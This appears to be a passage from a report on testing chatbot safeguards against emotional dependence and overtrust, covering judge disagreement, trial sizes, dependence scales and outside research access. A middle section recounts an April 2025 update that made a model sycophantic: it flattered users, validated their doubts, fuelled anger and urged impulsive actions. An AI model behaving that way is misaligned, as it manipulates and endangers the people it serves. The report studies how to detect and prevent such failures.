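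The judges' scores differed much more on the size of the effects. They led to different conclusions about statistical significance in 10 of 24 comparisons between one type of pressure and the control condition, and in seven of those 10 the direction of the effect also differed. The highest-scoring model's average was 7.1 times the lowest in Claude's scores but only 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0, so its scores for the control conversations were higher and left less room for an increase. A developer can therefore use such a test to choose between two models, but shouldn't take the "effect" in the formula from a single judge's scores.

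Human experts would still disagree to some extent. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings of the same reply had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other, slightly lower than their correlation of 0.49 with the AI judge. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

Most of these tests also leave out part of the product. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces, without the memory, system prompts and filters that ordinary users get. OpenAI ran the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with system-level safeguards switched off, to check the model's own behaviour. Testing one layer alone is a sensible way to find its weaknesses, but it can't show how well the safeguards work together. OpenAI also says it chose difficult cases, so the scores don't measure how often failures happen in normal use.

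### Measuring what happens to users

The measured effect of an update can vary widely with the measure used. On OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, the October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies from 50.7% to 97.6%, which means unacceptable replies fell by about 95%. In recent real conversations, the company estimated that they fell by about 80%. Experts who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers. These figures don't contradict one another, because the comparisons used different conversations and the experts' baseline was an older model. However, none of them measures whether any user became less dependent.

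To find that out, a company can release a safeguard to randomly chosen users and compare those users with everyone else after several weeks. To test two safeguards, it can use four groups: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. In the companion example, the retrained model should leave 60% of the harm and the cap 75%. If the two are independent, together they should leave 45%. If the group with both has 55% of the harm, the safeguards overlap, and if it has 35%, they strengthen each other.

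Such a trial may have to be very large. Suppose that 0.15% of users are dependent, in line with OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment, and that a safeguard reduces this by 40%. The standard formula gives about 52,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the safeguard reduces dependence by only 10%, the trial needs about a million per group. No university could recruit that many, but a million people is about an eighth of one percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. Comparing average questionnaire scores requires far fewer people, but a small change in the average could hide a large change in the few who are badly affected.

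Overtrust is best measured by counting the wrong answers that people act on. The insurance office could have an expert check a random sample of letters after staff have sent them. A chatbot company can't see what users do after they get an answer, but it could ask a random sample of those who sought medical or legal advice what they did, and have experts judge the answers the chatbot gave them. Planting errors in real medical advice to see who notices would be unethical.

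### Choosing a scale for dependence

Researchers have produced many questionnaires on dependence, so a company could pick the one that makes its product look best. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* found at least seven, each supported by only a few studies. According to *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, the established scales give consistent results, though they measure "overlapping but non-identical targets". It also calls for more evidence that the scales can predict later outcomes and detect change, both of which a test of a safeguard requires.

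*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that one scale uses "functional dependence" to mean trust in what a language model writes, while addiction researchers use the term for dependence that impairs a person's functioning. A safeguard against overtrust could therefore lower scores on that scale without affecting dependence in the addiction researchers' sense.

Two newer scales do not classify every bond with a chatbot as an illness. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) concerns the LLM-D12, which separates reliance on a chatbot for tasks from an emotional relationship with it. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to chatbots, used the results to write a 20-item questionnaire, and tested it on 673 Chinese users.

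| Scale | What it measures | Difficulty in testing a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, loss of control, impaired functioning | Covers one product and draws on criteria for addiction |
| LLMs Dependence Scale | Trust in a model's output; withdrawal, tolerance, impaired functioning | Combines overtrust with signs of addiction |
| LLM-D12 | Practical reliance; emotional relationship | A high score does not in itself mean that something is wrong |
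| Chen and colleagues' inventory | How real the bond feels, separation anxiety, emotional investment, romantic intimacy | Measures the bond, which may be harmless |

No total score in the table matches emotional dependence exactly. The separation anxiety items in Chen and colleagues' inventory cover distress at the chatbot's absence, but a company would have to add questions about time with friends, sleep, and work or school. It should choose the questions before it sees the results and report a separate score for each part. Otherwise, a safeguard could pass by reducing users' romantic feelings without reducing their isolation.

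Questionnaires can also miss people who see themselves as dependent, as they did with the 74 young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey. Those 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. Session length did not differ significantly between the two groups. A company that monitors only long sessions, as reminder laws encourage, could therefore overlook people who open the app often but briefly. A test should record how often people return and whether this is increasing, as well as total time.

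### A safeguard lost in an update

Test results from one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next. For example, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

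The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI had not decided to allow more flattery. But the company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Nobody noticed that the update had removed a safeguard that depended on the balance of training signals.

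OpenAI's checks before the release were extensive but included no specific test for sycophancy. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but a trial based on approval was bound to be a poor safeguard against flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals. OpenAI said that releasing the model was the wrong decision, promised to add tests for sycophancy, and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when other results were good.

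A company that adopts a combination of safeguards should therefore repeat its tests on every update, using the complete version that users will get, because separate tests of each change would not have caught this failure. It should decide before testing which results would stop the release, and keep the previous version ready. A weak safeguard can still be useful if it is fast. The system-prompt change reduced the problem within hours, while the company prepared a more reliable fix.

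Dependence is harder to check this way because it takes weeks to develop. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a four-week trial before each would have been possible, though it would have delayed them. A company could instead release the update but leave a small random group on the old version for a few months. Comparing the two groups will show whether the new version is more harmful. If it proves safer, the company should end the comparison early and move everyone to it.

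### Who should measure

Only the company can assign versions at random and see how millions of people use them. It may also earn more when people use its product more. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI says its goal is not to hold people's attention and it does not measure success by time spent. OpenAI may have meant both statements, but a company with this conflict of interest should not be the only judge of whether its users have become too attached.

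Companies may also fail to study whether users become attached to their chatbots. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its joint research with MIT, when the product already had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, but those tests still score the model's replies rather than measure users' attachment.

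Outside researchers currently work with much poorer data. Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations from a survey of 303 companion users, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats. Thirty-seven of those sent only screenshots. Of the rest, only 63 had usable dates in their files, and for half of those the history covered only a few hours. Researchers can use such data to describe what dependence looks like, but not to determine whether an update made it more common three months later.

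Better outside measurement would require at least four kinds of access:

- test accounts on the real product, with memory and all safeguards switched on
- notice of each update, with a record of which version each user had
- results from the company's randomised releases, including those it would prefer not to publish
- freedom to publish without the company's approval

Researchers could do most of this without reading users' conversations. They could send their analysis to run on the company's own computers and receive only totals, and ask for separate consent in the few studies that need full transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues took a similar precaution by running all their AI analysis on their own machines, so no donated chats went to an outside company.

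A study can be only partly independent of the companies that make chatbots. One lead researcher on the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues works for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistant, and another is a paid consultant to the company. Microsoft also funded the part in which clinicians rated replies. The researchers disclosed these ties and published their data, so others can check the results. A regulator could go further by requiring companies to give access to researchers they neither choose nor pay.

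None of this would work for the smallest services. At OpenAI's rate, an app with 400 users would have fewer than one dependent user on average, so its operator could not learn anything from the app's own figures. The proposed European KIDS Act would probably also exempt the app from monitoring after release. The operator could still run a public many-turn test before each update and adopt safeguards that had worked in trials on larger products.
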